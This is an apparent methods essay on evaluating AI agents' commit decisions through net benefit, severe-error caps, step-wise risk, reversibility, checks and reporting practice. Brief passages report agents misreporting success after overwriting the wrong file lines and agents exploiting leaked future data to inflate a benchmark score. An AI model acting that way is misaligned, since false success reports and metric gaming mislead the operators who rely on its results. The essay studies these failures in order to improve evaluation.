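| Right acts | 80% | 88% |
| Ordinary wrong acts | 2% | 1% |
| Severe errors | 0 | 2 |
| Upper limit on severe error rate | 0.075% | 0.157% |
| Cap of 0.1% | Met | Not shown |
| Net benefit at w = 5, without severe errors | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Agent B has the higher curve at every w, but only agent A has met the cap. Agent B hasn't clearly broken the cap, since its observed rate of severe errors, 0.05%, is below it. If that rate continued, B would need about 10,500 runs in all to meet the cap. The cap alone doesn't show how much better B is at ordinary work. At w = 5, that advantage outweighs B's two severe errors unless the harm of a severe error is more than about 260 times the benefit of a right act.

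The figure from the last step can also show that a cap is too loose. If a severe error has a weight of 1,000, agent A could lose up to 0.75 per task, which is more than its net benefit of 0.70. An operator who uses that weight needs a stricter cap. A cap of 0.01% would limit the loss to 0.1, but an agent would need about 30,000 clean runs to meet it.

The same cap on the rate of severe errors should apply to human staff. If staff exceed the cap, or if nobody has measured their rate, rejecting an agent for exceeding the cap may not make customers safer.

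## Sequences of actions and irreversible steps

A decision curve describes a single choice between acting and not acting. An agent that rebooks a passenger makes a series of choices as it looks up the booking, searches for seats, cancels one ticket and buys another. Each step can affect the next, some mistakes are easier to fix than others, and the agent can often check something before it commits.

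### Risk over many steps

Suppose that every step has the same chance h of causing harm, whatever happened before it. The chance that a run of T steps causes harm at least once is then

1 − (1 − h)^T.

If h is 0.1%, a run of 100 steps has a 9.5% chance of causing harm. At w = 10, that risk cancels almost all the benefit of a completed task. To keep the risk for the whole run within a cap of 0.1%, the risk per step would have to be about 0.001%. The same arithmetic applies to success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right would complete fewer than half of tasks that need 69 correct steps.

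Real agents don't have a constant risk. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks fitted a constant failure rate for each minute a human would take to do the task. Ord later withdrew this hypothesis, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he concludes that the failure rate falls during a task. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a plot of success against task length can't show such a fall, because tasks differ in difficulty.

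To see why, suppose that one task in ten has a 1% risk of harm per step and the other nine have none. The average risk at the first step is still 0.1%, but only 6.3% of 100-step runs cause harm. The risk also appears to fall over time, although no task has become safer, because the dangerous runs tend to cause harm early and the safe ones remain.

Zhao also tested whether the same step is equally easy in a short task and a long one. The model Qwen3-8B worked through a chain of simple calculations, each using the previous result. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to explain most of the difference.

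The steps are not independent either. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) interrupted an agent partway through simulated household tasks and added failed actions to its record of the run, without changing anything in the simulated house. One failed action lowered the success rate by about 4.5 percentage points, and three lowered it by about 8.5. Neutral text of the same length also lowered the success rate, but by 1.9 to 3.8 points less.

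Dependence can also make long tasks safer than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 connected subtasks. Leaving out groups of chains that no model or almost no model could complete, the models completed 74% of the longest chains, compared with the 41% expected if subtasks had failed independently. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which skips some intermediate results. Failures also cluster, since a model that manages the early parts of a chain tends to manage the later ones. Two of the nine simulated settings accounted for at least 167 of the 219 failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not an established law.

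The risk also depends on the kind of step. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 14% to 18% of agents' steps on τ-bench changed anything. When Claude Sonnet 4 took one more or one fewer of these steps than the reference solution on airline tasks, its odds of success fell by 96%. One more or one fewer reading step lowered them by 19%. The grading exaggerates this contrast, because τ-bench checks the final database, which reading can't alter. Even so, an evaluator who multiplies the risk per step by the total number of steps will probably overstate the chance of harm. If only 16 of 100 steps can do harm, and each has a risk of 0.1%, the chance of harm is about 1.6%.

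### When to score the whole run

Expected harm is easier to add up across steps than the chance of harm. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *CASEL* that a run's total expected harm is the sum of the expected harm from each step, even when the steps depend on one another. In both of the earlier 100-step examples, an agent that keeps going after an error takes an average of 0.1 harmful steps per run. If each harmful step does separate damage, as five wrong refunds would, the evaluator should subtract 0.1w. If the first error does all the damage, the evaluator should subtract 0.095w when every task is equally risky and 0.063w when the risk is concentrated in one task out of ten.

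An evaluator can score steps separately if each one has its own correct answer and its own consequences. When the value of one step depends on another, it only makes sense to score the whole run. Suppose a passenger wants to give up their ticket and move to a later flight, which has an 80% chance of having a free seat. Moving the passenger is worth 1, leaving them on the original flight is worth 0, and leaving them with no flight is worth −10.

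An agent that cancels the ticket before looking for a seat, as some agents in *AgentAbstain* did, has an expected net benefit of

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2.

An agent that looks for a seat first and cancels only if it finds one has a net benefit of 0.8. Both agents take the same two steps, but the second one knows the result of the search before it does anything drastic. (It should also buy the new ticket before it cancels the old one, in case somebody else takes the seat.)

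Scoring each step separately would rank these agents in the wrong order. For 100 passengers, the first agent cancels all 100 tickets and books 80 new ones, while the second cancels 80 and books 80. A grader that counted every cancellation as correct would rank the first agent higher, even though it left 20 people without a flight.

### Reversibility as part of w

The loss of 10 assumes that the passenger can't get the old seat back. If the airline would restore the booking for a fee, and the fee and inconvenience together amounted to a loss of 2, cancelling first would have a net benefit of 0.4, which is better than doing nothing but still worse than the other order.

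*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. An agent can exactly undo a reversible action, such as creating a file. It can make up for a compensable action at a cost, such as the fee for cancelling a ticket. An irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of some data, has no remedy or only a prohibitively expensive one.

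This classification can help to set w, but somebody also has to notice the mistake. Let r be the chance that somebody notices in time, c the cost of putting the mistake right, and H the harm if it stands, with both costs in units of the benefit of a right act. Then

w = rc + (1 − r)H.

The table uses invented figures, with r = 90% and H = 20 for every action that changes something.

| Class | Cost of remedy, c | w | Threshold |
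|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | – | 0 | 0% |
| Reversible | 0.1 | 2.1 | 68% |
| Compensable | 3 | 4.7 | 82% |
| Irreversible | None available | 20 | 95% |

Almost all of the w for the reversible action comes from the one mistake in ten that nobody notices. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes an agent that replaces lines 40 to 52 of a file that has shifted by one line since the agent last read it. The agent overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. The edit is easy to undo, but only once someone notices the damage, which may not happen until much later.

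Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model can't remove the burden of compensating for an action the agent has already taken. Developers can reduce that burden by changing the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel, or by moving irreversible steps to the end of the task. In their experiments with simulated tools, users changed a request after the agent had already done something that conflicted with the new version. When the agent went back to the first conflicting action and continued from there, a language model rated the results 3.07 out of 5 on average. Starting again from the beginning scored 3.17, but discarded about 11 completed actions per run instead of about one. An agent that knew the final request from the start scored 3.79, so neither method fully made up for learning about the change late.

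### A third option

With an 80% chance of a seat and a w of 10, the threshold for cancelling immediately is 91%. A rule that allows only acting or abstaining would therefore leave the passenger on the original flight, for a net benefit of zero. Looking for a seat before cancelling has a net benefit of 0.8, but the rule doesn't include that option.

Doctors have the same third option, since they can test a patient before deciding whether to treat. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that Pauker and Kassirer replaced the single treatment threshold with two. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test first between the two, because the result can change the decision enough to justify the test only in that range.

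*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas for both thresholds, which also work for an agent. Let p be the probability that an action is right. A check costs k, lets a share a of right actions through and stops a share b of wrong ones. The net benefit of each option is

- withholding the action: 0
- acting immediately: p − (1 − p)w
- checking first: ap − (1 − b)(1 − p)w − k.

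Checking is better than withholding if p is above

((1 − b)w + k)/(a + (1 − b)w),

and better than acting immediately if p is below

(bw − k)/(bw + 1 − a).

Suppose that w is 9 and that using a check reduces the value of a decision by 0.05. The check passes 98% of right actions and stops 90% of wrong ones. The threshold for acting without the check is 90%, but an agent that has the check should use it whenever p is between about 51% and 99%. The check is most valuable at p = 90%, where using it is worth 0.74 and both acting without it and withholding are worth zero.

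Trying the action in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system), asking the user a question and seeking a person's approval are all checks in this sense, but they differ in how much time and effort they take and how often they give the wrong answer. Cuadron and colleagues had an agent ask for confirmation only before steps that change something, which interrupted the simulated user about once in six turns. They also reminded the agent of the rules before those steps and removed stale material from its context. Together, these measures raised one model's success rate by a relative 28% on airline tasks and 11% on retail tasks.

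The agent also has to decide when to stop gathering evidence. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small model that can hand its work to a stronger one. As with escalation to a person, the small model should hand over a finished answer if its chance of being right is below a threshold. Earlier in the task, it may be better to continue even below the threshold, because the next step could settle the question. For an agent whose actions change things, this is a reason to delay commit actions as long as waiting keeps both options open.

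Gathering information occasionally does harm. A read receipt tells the sender that somebody has opened a message, and some laboratory tests use up the only sample. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with time-travel puzzles in which an agent can't change any past event it has read about. In puzzles where one record was better left unread, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read it in 56% of attempts and succeeded in 67%, compared with 91% for the best strategy. When every record carried a note that reading it could rule out some changes, the model read the harmful one in 1% of attempts.

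### CASEL's rule

CASEL is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and decides how closely to examine each proposed action. It estimates the probability that the action is wrong and, on a scale from 0 to 1, how serious the consequences would be. The product of the two is the expected harm. CASEL then calculates a cost for each possible response:

cost = (share of risk remaining) × (probability of failure) × (consequence) + cost of computing + cost of a person's time.

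CASEL chooses the response with the lowest cost. The main responses are to run the action directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox or ask a person to approve it. CASEL can also abstain or ask the user to clarify the request, although the experiments never used abstention. Its four reversibility classes, which are like those of Zhai and colleagues, determine which responses are available. For example, a sandbox isn't an option for an irreversible commitment, and approval is only an option for actions that the agent can't exactly undo.

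A search and an irreversible transfer might each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If the search has a consequence of 0.05, its expected harm is 0.01. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, verification removes 58% of the risk but has a standard cost of 0.02, so it isn't worth using for the search. If the transfer has a consequence of 0.9, its expected harm is 0.18. Verification lowers the total cost to about 0.10 and approval lowers it to about 0.06, so CASEL requests approval. A rule based only on uncertainty would treat the two actions the same way.

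Each of the simulation's 20 repetitions covered 120,000 actions, in runs of 20. Of these, 58% only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. Computing cost the same under every rule in the table except "no checks".

| Rule | Runs with no errors | Runs with a serious error | Average harm per run | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 29.5% | 32.8% | 0.428 | 0% |
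| Rank by probability of failure | 48.8% | 14.8% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Rank by consequence | 43.5% | 4.4% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Rank by probability × consequence | 46.3% | 5.8% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 47.0% | 7.0% | 0.123 | 8.7% |
| CASEL, verification only | 46.6% | 15.5% | 0.194 | 0% |
| CASEL with a risk budget per run | 45.8% | 11.8% | 0.167 | 4.3% |

CASEL halved the share of runs with a serious error compared with ranking by uncertainty, although slightly fewer of its runs were error-free. Comparing success rates would therefore have favoured ranking by uncertainty, the more harmful rule. Most of CASEL's advantage came from weighing consequences and having several responses to choose from. Ranking actions by probability times consequence caused about as much harm as CASEL but needed 45% more approvals.

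The risk budget did worse. It kept a running total of the risk from actions that had run without a check, and once the total reached a limit, it required a check on every later action. This used up checks on low-risk actions late in the run, even though an action's expected harm is the same whatever came before it.

These results come from a simulation with no real agent, and they depend on assumptions about how well the checks work, such as that approval removes 96% of the risk. When every check was half as effective, serious errors under CASEL rose from 7.0% to 21.0% of runs, not far below the 24.3% from ranking by uncertainty. The cost formula also leaves out correct actions that a check stops, which net benefit would count as a loss.

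### Giving credit for checks

A benchmark that awarded points for each check would encourage agents to check everything. It is better to let a check earn its credit through the result. The evaluator can run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the opportunity to check, and calculate

value of checking = (w × wrong acts prevented − right acts lost − total cost of checks)/N.

Suppose an agent without checks takes 80 right actions and 10 wrong ones in 100 tasks. With 150 checks, it takes 78 right actions and 2 wrong ones. If each check counts as a loss of 0.02 right actions, the agent's net benefit at w = 9 rises from −0.10 to 0.57. The checks increase net benefit if w is above about 0.6.

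This works only if the tasks contain problems that a check can reveal. Wan and colleagues require every obstacle in their benchmark to be discoverable, because hidden ones reward reckless guessing. The agent must also be able to inspect the environment until it commits. If the evaluator stops it earlier and applies an external threshold, every doubtful case becomes either an act or an abstention, even if a quick check would have settled it.

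The airline's 100 payment requests from the earlier example show how much this can matter. Sixty were 98% likely to be right, 25 were 80% likely and 15 were 40% likely. The next table compares an ideal agent that can only act or withhold with one that can also use the check described above. The check costs 0.05, passes 98% of right actions and stops 90% of wrong ones.

| w | Act or withhold | Act, check or withhold |
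|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.43 |

At w = 99, the two-option curve suggests the airline has no use for the agent. With the check, the agent can safely handle the 60 most promising requests, because the check stops most of the few wrong payments among them. An evaluator can show this by plotting "check, then decide" as a separate line. This line assumes that the check catches 90% of errors on every kind of request. If the agent only rereads its own reasoning, it may repeat its mistake, so the evaluator should measure the check's error rates on the agent's actual mistakes.

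## Summarising and reporting the result

Leaderboards usually show only one number per agent, so evaluators will want to reduce each decision curve to a single score. The obvious choice is the area under the curve or, equivalently, its average height.

### Why the area is hard to interpret

A gain of 0.01 in net benefit is always equivalent to one more right act per 100 cases. At a threshold of 50%, it is also equivalent to one fewer wrong act per 100 cases, but at 99% it is equivalent to one fewer per 9,900 cases. An average over thresholds therefore combines results that give the same wrong act very different weights. Over the full range from 0% to 100%, an agent that makes wrong acts at every threshold has no finite average, because its net benefit falls without limit as the threshold approaches 100%.

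The average net benefit over a limited range depends on how the evaluator spaces the axis. The table uses the AgentAbstain rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 with a base rate of 5%, at which Opus overtakes Gemini at w = 19.6. Each row averages net benefit from w = 1 to w = 99, equivalent to thresholds from 50% to 99%.

| Spacing of the axis | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Average w |
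|---|---|---|---|
| Even steps in t | 0.74 | 0.65 | 7.0 |
| Even steps in log w | 0.49 | 0.50 | 21 |
| Even steps in w | −0.01 | 0.20 | 50 |

The ranking changes even though the agents, the tasks and the range stay the same. These agents' decisions don't depend on w, so their net benefit is a straight line in w, and its average equals its value at the average w. An evaluator who reports the area has therefore chosen a single w without stating it.

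Even with the right spacing, adding up net benefit across thresholds assumes that a right act is worth the same at each one. In *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard and colleagues show that this is often false in medicine. Older men may need a higher threshold for a prostate biopsy, partly because complications are more likely and partly because finding a cancer gains them fewer years of life.

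The assumption is reasonable for an agent that deletes old files, if some users have backups and others don't. The benefit of a tidy disk is the same for both groups, and only the harm of a mistake differs. It fails for refunds of different sizes. Suppose an agent acts rightly on 60% of requests and wrongly on 5%. Nine requests in ten are small, with a w of 5, and the tenth is large, with a w of 20. The agent's net benefit is 0.35 on small requests and −0.40 on large ones, for an average of 0.275. But if a right act on a large request is worth ten times as much as one on a small request, the total is

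0.9 × 1 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 10 × (−0.40) = −0.085,

and the company would do better without the agent. An evaluator who knows how often each kind of request occurs, and what it is worth, can use such a weighted sum. A public benchmark rarely has that information.

### Cost curves and Brier curves

Cost curves plot the loss from mistakes instead of the net benefit. In the version that Millard and colleagues examine, the costs of the two mistakes always add up to 2. Let M be the number of right acts that the agent missed and W the number of wrong acts. The loss is

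2 × [(1 − t) × M/N + t × W/N].

The usual cost curve uses the best possible cut-off on the model's scores at each t. A Brier curve uses t itself as the cut-off, as a decision curve does, so it also shows the loss from miscalibration. The area under the Brier curve is the Brier score, the average squared error of the stated probabilities.

Each point on a Brier curve corresponds to a point on the decision curve:

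net benefit = (1 − q) − loss/(2(1 − t)),

where 1 − q is the share of should-act tasks, or the prevalence in medicine. At any one threshold, q and t are the same for every agent, so the agent with the lowest loss also has the highest net benefit. A reader who knows their own threshold will make the same choice from either plot, and the two differ only when someone compares or combines results across thresholds.

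Net benefit is also measured relative to never acting, while loss is measured relative to making no mistakes. Millard and colleagues suggest that loss is more natural when software replaces people whose decisions everyone treats as correct, such as reviewers who screen research articles. Loss would also suit an airline that compares its agent with staff whose decisions it treats as correct.

### What recalibration could gain

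Millard and colleagues also borrow an idea from cost curves to improve the decision curve. At each threshold t, the evaluator keeps the weight w = t/(1 − t) but tries every possible cut-off on the stated probabilities, then plots the highest net benefit. The gap between this curve, the upper envelope, and the ordinary decision curve is the net benefit that recalibration alone could add. In their simulated example, with 20% positive cases, the gap is substantial at thresholds from 10% to 60%.

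The overconfident airline agent from the earlier example has a net benefit of only 0.23 at a threshold of 90%, because it makes payments that it considers 95% likely to be right but that are really 80% likely to be. A cut-off slightly above 95% would exclude those payments and raise its net benefit to 0.48, the same as the ideal agent's. Recalibration can recover all the net benefit the agent loses because the agent ranks the payments correctly. If it gave every payment the same probability, the envelope would be no higher than the better of paying all of them and paying none.

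In a small test, the envelope somewhat overstates the achievable net benefit, because the evaluator picks each cut-off on the same tasks used to score it. Before promising an operator the gain, the evaluator should recalibrate on one set of tasks and measure net benefit on another.

### Averaging over a plausible range

The Brier score is a single number, and some researchers have used it to choose between medical tests. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argue that this can lead to choosing the wrong test. In their example, 20% of patients having cancer surgery have cancer in nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes does little harm, while missing the cancer leads to a recurrence, so the threshold for removing them should be low. One test has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, and the other has a sensitivity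 of 95% and a specificity of 50%. The more specific test has the better Brier score, although the more sensitive one is clearly better for these patients.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, reply that the fault lies in the range. They work with regret, which is half the loss above:

regret = (1 − t) × M/N + t × W/N.

The Brier score is twice the average regret over all thresholds from 0 to 100%. The specific test has less regret at every threshold above 20%, which is four-fifths of that range, but a sensible surgeon would not use most of those thresholds. Flores and colleagues therefore average regret only between two plausible limits, a and b.

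The table compares the scores. The two averages over 5% to 20% follow from the tests' error rates.

| Score | Specific test | Sensitive test | Preferred test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.140 | 0.410 | Specific |
| Net benefit at 5% | 0.098 | 0.169 | Sensitive |
| Net benefit at 20% | 0.090 | 0.090 | Neither |
| Average regret, even steps in t | 0.093 | 0.059 | Sensitive |
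| Average regret, even steps in log w | 0.093 | 0.053 | Sensitive |

When a model or agent gives probabilities, the evaluator doesn't need to draw the curve to calculate the average. Let y be 1 if the action is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let s be the stated probability. Move s and y to the nearest limit if they lie outside the range from a to b, and call the results s′ and y′. Then

average regret = mean of [(y − s′)² − (y − y′)²]/(2(b − a)).

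This is the bounded Brier score, apart from the factor of 2. (The main text of the paper leaves out the 2, but the proof in its appendix includes it.) The bounded log loss spaces the thresholds evenly in log w instead:

average regret = mean of [ℓ(s′) − ℓ(y′)]/(log w_b − log w_a),

where ℓ(p) is −log p if the action is right and −log(1 − p) if it is wrong, and w_a and w_b are the ratios at the two limits. (The printed formula has the sign reversed.) The log version suits agents better, because their plausible ratios may run from 1 to 99 or beyond.

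Limiting the range of thresholds can change which model scores best. Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk for deciding who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Experts have proposed thresholds between 1.66% and 3% for this decision. One model, trained for a 2% threshold, had the worst ordinary log loss (0.193, against about 0.156 for the others), but it had the best bounded log loss between 1.66% and 3% (0.0123, against 0.0153).

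A bounded score still needs an assumption about value. Instead of fixing the benefit of a right act, as net benefit does, it gives a right act a value of 1 − t and subtracts t for a wrong one, so the two amounts always sum to 1. Flores and colleagues justify this with the case where acting has the same downside whether or not it was necessary, and everyone agrees on how bad it is to miss a case that needed action. This fits a refund fairly well, because the airline pays out the same money either way, but it doesn't fit deleting files, where the harm arises only when the deletion is wrong.

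A bounded score also doesn't help much with an agent whose decisions stay fixed. The agent's average regret over a range equals its regret at the average threshold, so the score again reduces to regret at a single w. Over the range from w = 1 to w = 99, averaging in even steps of t gives the same ranking as w = 2.9, and averaging in even steps of log w gives the same ranking as w = 5.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first in both cases, but an operator whose w is 40 can't use either ranking to choose an agent.

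Scores of this kind can be compared only when they come from the same tasks. Hoessly (2026) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a model that predicts every patient's true risk exactly has an expected Brier score of 0.25 if all the risks are 50%, and 0 if every risk is either 0 or 100%. A lower score on another benchmark may only mean that its tasks are easier to predict.

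### Which summary to use

An evaluator often doesn't need a summary number. If one agent has the highest net benefit across the range of reasonable ratios, the report can recommend it to everyone whose ratio falls in that range, as Vickers and colleagues advise for clinical models. If the lines cross, the most useful summary is a list of the ratios at which the best option changes, including the ratio at which a reference policy becomes best.

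| Situation | What to report |
|---|---|
| One operator with a known w | Net benefit at that w |
| Many operators, one agent always best | That agent and the range of w |
| Many operators, lines cross | The values of w at which the best option changes |
| A leaderboard that needs one number | Average regret, with the range and spacing stated |
| Agent with doubtful probabilities | The decision curve and its upper envelope |
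| Staff who can review only a fixed number of cases | A measure of ranking, such as precision among the cases reviewed |

The last row comes from a distinction made by Flores and colleagues. Net benefit treats each decision as independent, but if staff have time for only 20 escalated requests a day, escalating one request means not escalating another. The agent then has to put the most doubtful cases first.

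Researchers don't often match the measure to the decision in this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the measures in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At the two conferences that weren't about health, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, which fixes w at 1.

### How reports go wrong

Even a correctly calculated curve can support a bad conclusion. Vickers describes the usual mistakes in *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023):

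1. The report doesn't specify the decision.
2. The range of thresholds is too wide.
3. Most of the plot is empty space below zero.
4. The curve shows random jumps from a small sample.
5. The investigators choose the threshold from the results.
6. They ignore a poor result.
7. They don't correct for testing a model on the data used to build it.

*A Systematic Review of the Literature Demonstrates Some Errors...* (Capogrosso, 2019) found that clinical researchers do most of this well. They interpreted the curve correctly in 92% of the studies reviewed and clearly stated the decision in 81%. But in 61% of the studies where they corrected a model for overfitting, they didn't make clear whether they had also corrected the curve.

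A decision curve needs a specified decision, because a threshold only has meaning for a particular action. *Ulnar styloid abduction angle*, a clinical paper on diagnosing a torn wrist ligament from an X-ray, uses its curve to judge whether patients need "further advanced investigations or interventions". A scan and an operation do very different amounts of harm, so the same threshold can't apply to both. Drawing one curve for sending emails, deleting files and paying invoices would be the same mistake in an agent benchmark. Vickers allows an exception for general forecasts, such as how long a cancer patient will live, because patients use them for many personal decisions. That exception doesn't apply to a benchmark of commit actions, where the action the agent took is known.

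The wrist paper also reports a benefit over too wide a range of thresholds, from about 10% to 85%, which it calls "an extremely wide range". Nobody would demand an 85% chance of a torn ligament before ordering a harmless scan, which makes much of that range irrelevant to the decision. Similarly, a large advantage at w = 0.1 is irrelevant for an agent that pays refunds, because few airlines would accept ten wrong payments for each right one.

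Investigators shouldn't choose thresholds based on where a model does well. Vickers gives the example of a cancer model whose curve is above both reference policies at thresholds from 25% to 50%. Doctors typically do a biopsy at a risk of about 10%, where the model does worse than a biopsy for everyone, so recommending it for thresholds from 25% to 50% wouldn't help them. The airline agent does better than faultless staff only if w is below 3.4. A developer can report that figure, but shouldn't use it to declare that the right w is 3. The operator has to estimate w from the consequences of a wrong payment, preferably before seeing any results.

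The investigator in Vickers's example could also ignore a poor result by writing that the model "showed net benefit over a wide range of threshold probabilities", which is true but not a reason to use the model. A developer would do the same by reporting that the airline agent beats never acting until w reaches 11.4, without adding that the current staff do better than the agent once w reaches 6.7.

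Developers often try many prompts on the test tasks and report the best result, which tends to overstate the agent's net benefit. For example, the earlier agent that acts rightly on 60% of tasks and wrongly on 5% has a true net benefit of 0.15 at w = 9. If a developer tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 250 tasks, the best result is expected to be about 0.40 if the prompts' errors are independent, and lower if they tend to fail on the same tasks. The overstatement grows with w, because avoiding a few wrong acts by chance then raises the measured net benefit more.

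In simulations with clinical models, Vickers and colleagues found that repeated tenfold cross-validation was the best correction for overfitting. The investigator splits the data into ten parts, tests on each part a model built from the other nine, and repeats this with new splits. An agent developer can likewise choose the prompt or cut-off using nine parts and test it on the tenth, but should keep tasks made from one template in the same part. Otherwise the test tasks will closely resemble the ones used for tuning. It is simpler to test on a separate set of tasks that nobody has used for tuning.

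Vickers's advice on the two errors about the plot's appearance needs some adjustment for agents. He suggests cutting off the vertical axis just below zero, which shows readers where a model becomes harmful without leaving a large empty area on the plot. This also works for agents if the reference policies stay visible. He also recommends smoothing the curve, though he notes that some statisticians would rather show the raw data. Smoothing would be wrong for an agent that states its confidence only in steps of 10%, because the jumps in its curve are real changes in what it would do.

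### Information the agent won't have

A model can also look good because the test contains information that won't be available when someone uses the model. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in AI agents that build models to predict which hospital patients will die. For example, the length of a patient's stay is a good predictor, but nobody knows it at admission.

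The agents had to maximise the area under the ROC curve on simulated patient records. When the prompt didn't specify when the prediction would be made, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra each used information from after admission in all ten runs. When the prompt told them to predict at admission, neither used it in any of ten runs. Claude Fable 5.1 didn't use it in any of its six runs, three with the instruction and three without. In these runs, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra therefore used the later information because the objective was incomplete, not because they disobeyed an instruction.

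Bao and colleagues measured the effect on net benefit by refitting a model without the later information it had used. The decision was whether to escalate a patient's care, and they fixed the range of thresholds at 2% to 10% before the final test. On all three datasets, the apparent net benefit was higher than the deployable net benefit throughout the range. The table shows the results for the two sets of real records at a threshold of 5%.

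| Records | Share who died | Apparent net benefit | Deployable net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, one hospital | 2.0% | 0.0138 | 0.0085 |
| 12 Chinese hospitals | 0.5% | 0.0024 | 0.0013 |

The later information accounts for 38% of the apparent net benefit in the first row and 46% in the second. At a threshold of 2% on the simulated records, removing it left the model slightly worse than escalating care for everyone. A decision curve can't show this problem, because the leaked information raises the curve.

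An agent that pays refunds could benefit in the same way if evaluators test it on old requests. The customer's record might already contain the staff's decision or a note that the payment went through, so the agent could copy an answer that it wouldn't have for a new request. Evaluators can prevent this by removing everything recorded after the moment when the agent has to decide.

Searching for suspicious column names isn't enough to catch leaks. When Bao and colleagues gave the leaking columns harmless names, such as "severity index" for length of stay, a filter for known names went from catching the leak in ten out of ten runs to catching it in none. A check that traced each column to its source still caught it every time, though it would miss a leak if the agent gave a false source.

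Bao and colleagues report six pass-or-fail results, including one for net benefit, and refuse to combine them into a score. They argue that agents would then optimise the score, which is how the problem arose. Independent experts haven't yet validated the checks, and the researchers chose the numerical limits themselves. But an agent benchmark could sensibly treat leaked answers as a similar failed check, and reject the result whatever its net benefit.

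### A checklist for a benchmark report

A report should give readers enough information to redraw the curve with their own w and base rate. The last column fills in the checklist for the invented airline agent that can abstain and escalate.

| Item | What to report | Airline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The commit action, the rule for when it is right, and the model, prompt and software | Whether to pay compensation under the airline's policy |
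| Outcome counts | Every outcome, counted on one set of tasks not used for tuning | 54 right acts, 5 wrong acts, 3 harmless failures, 25 abstentions, 13 escalations |
| Base rate | The share of should-abstain tasks in the test and, if known, in real use | 30% in the test |
| Range of w | Both limits and the reasons for them, fixed before the test | For example, 1 to 20 |
| Reference policies | Never acting, never abstaining and current practice, on the same plot | Net benefit of 0, 0.62 − 0.34w and 0.37 − 0.02w |
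| Uncertainty | Intervals that allow for repeated runs and grading errors | Wrong acts in 5% of requests, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 11.3% before grading errors |
| Severe harms | The definition, the count and the upper limit, listed separately from the curve | If none occurred in the 100 requests, an upper limit of about 3% |
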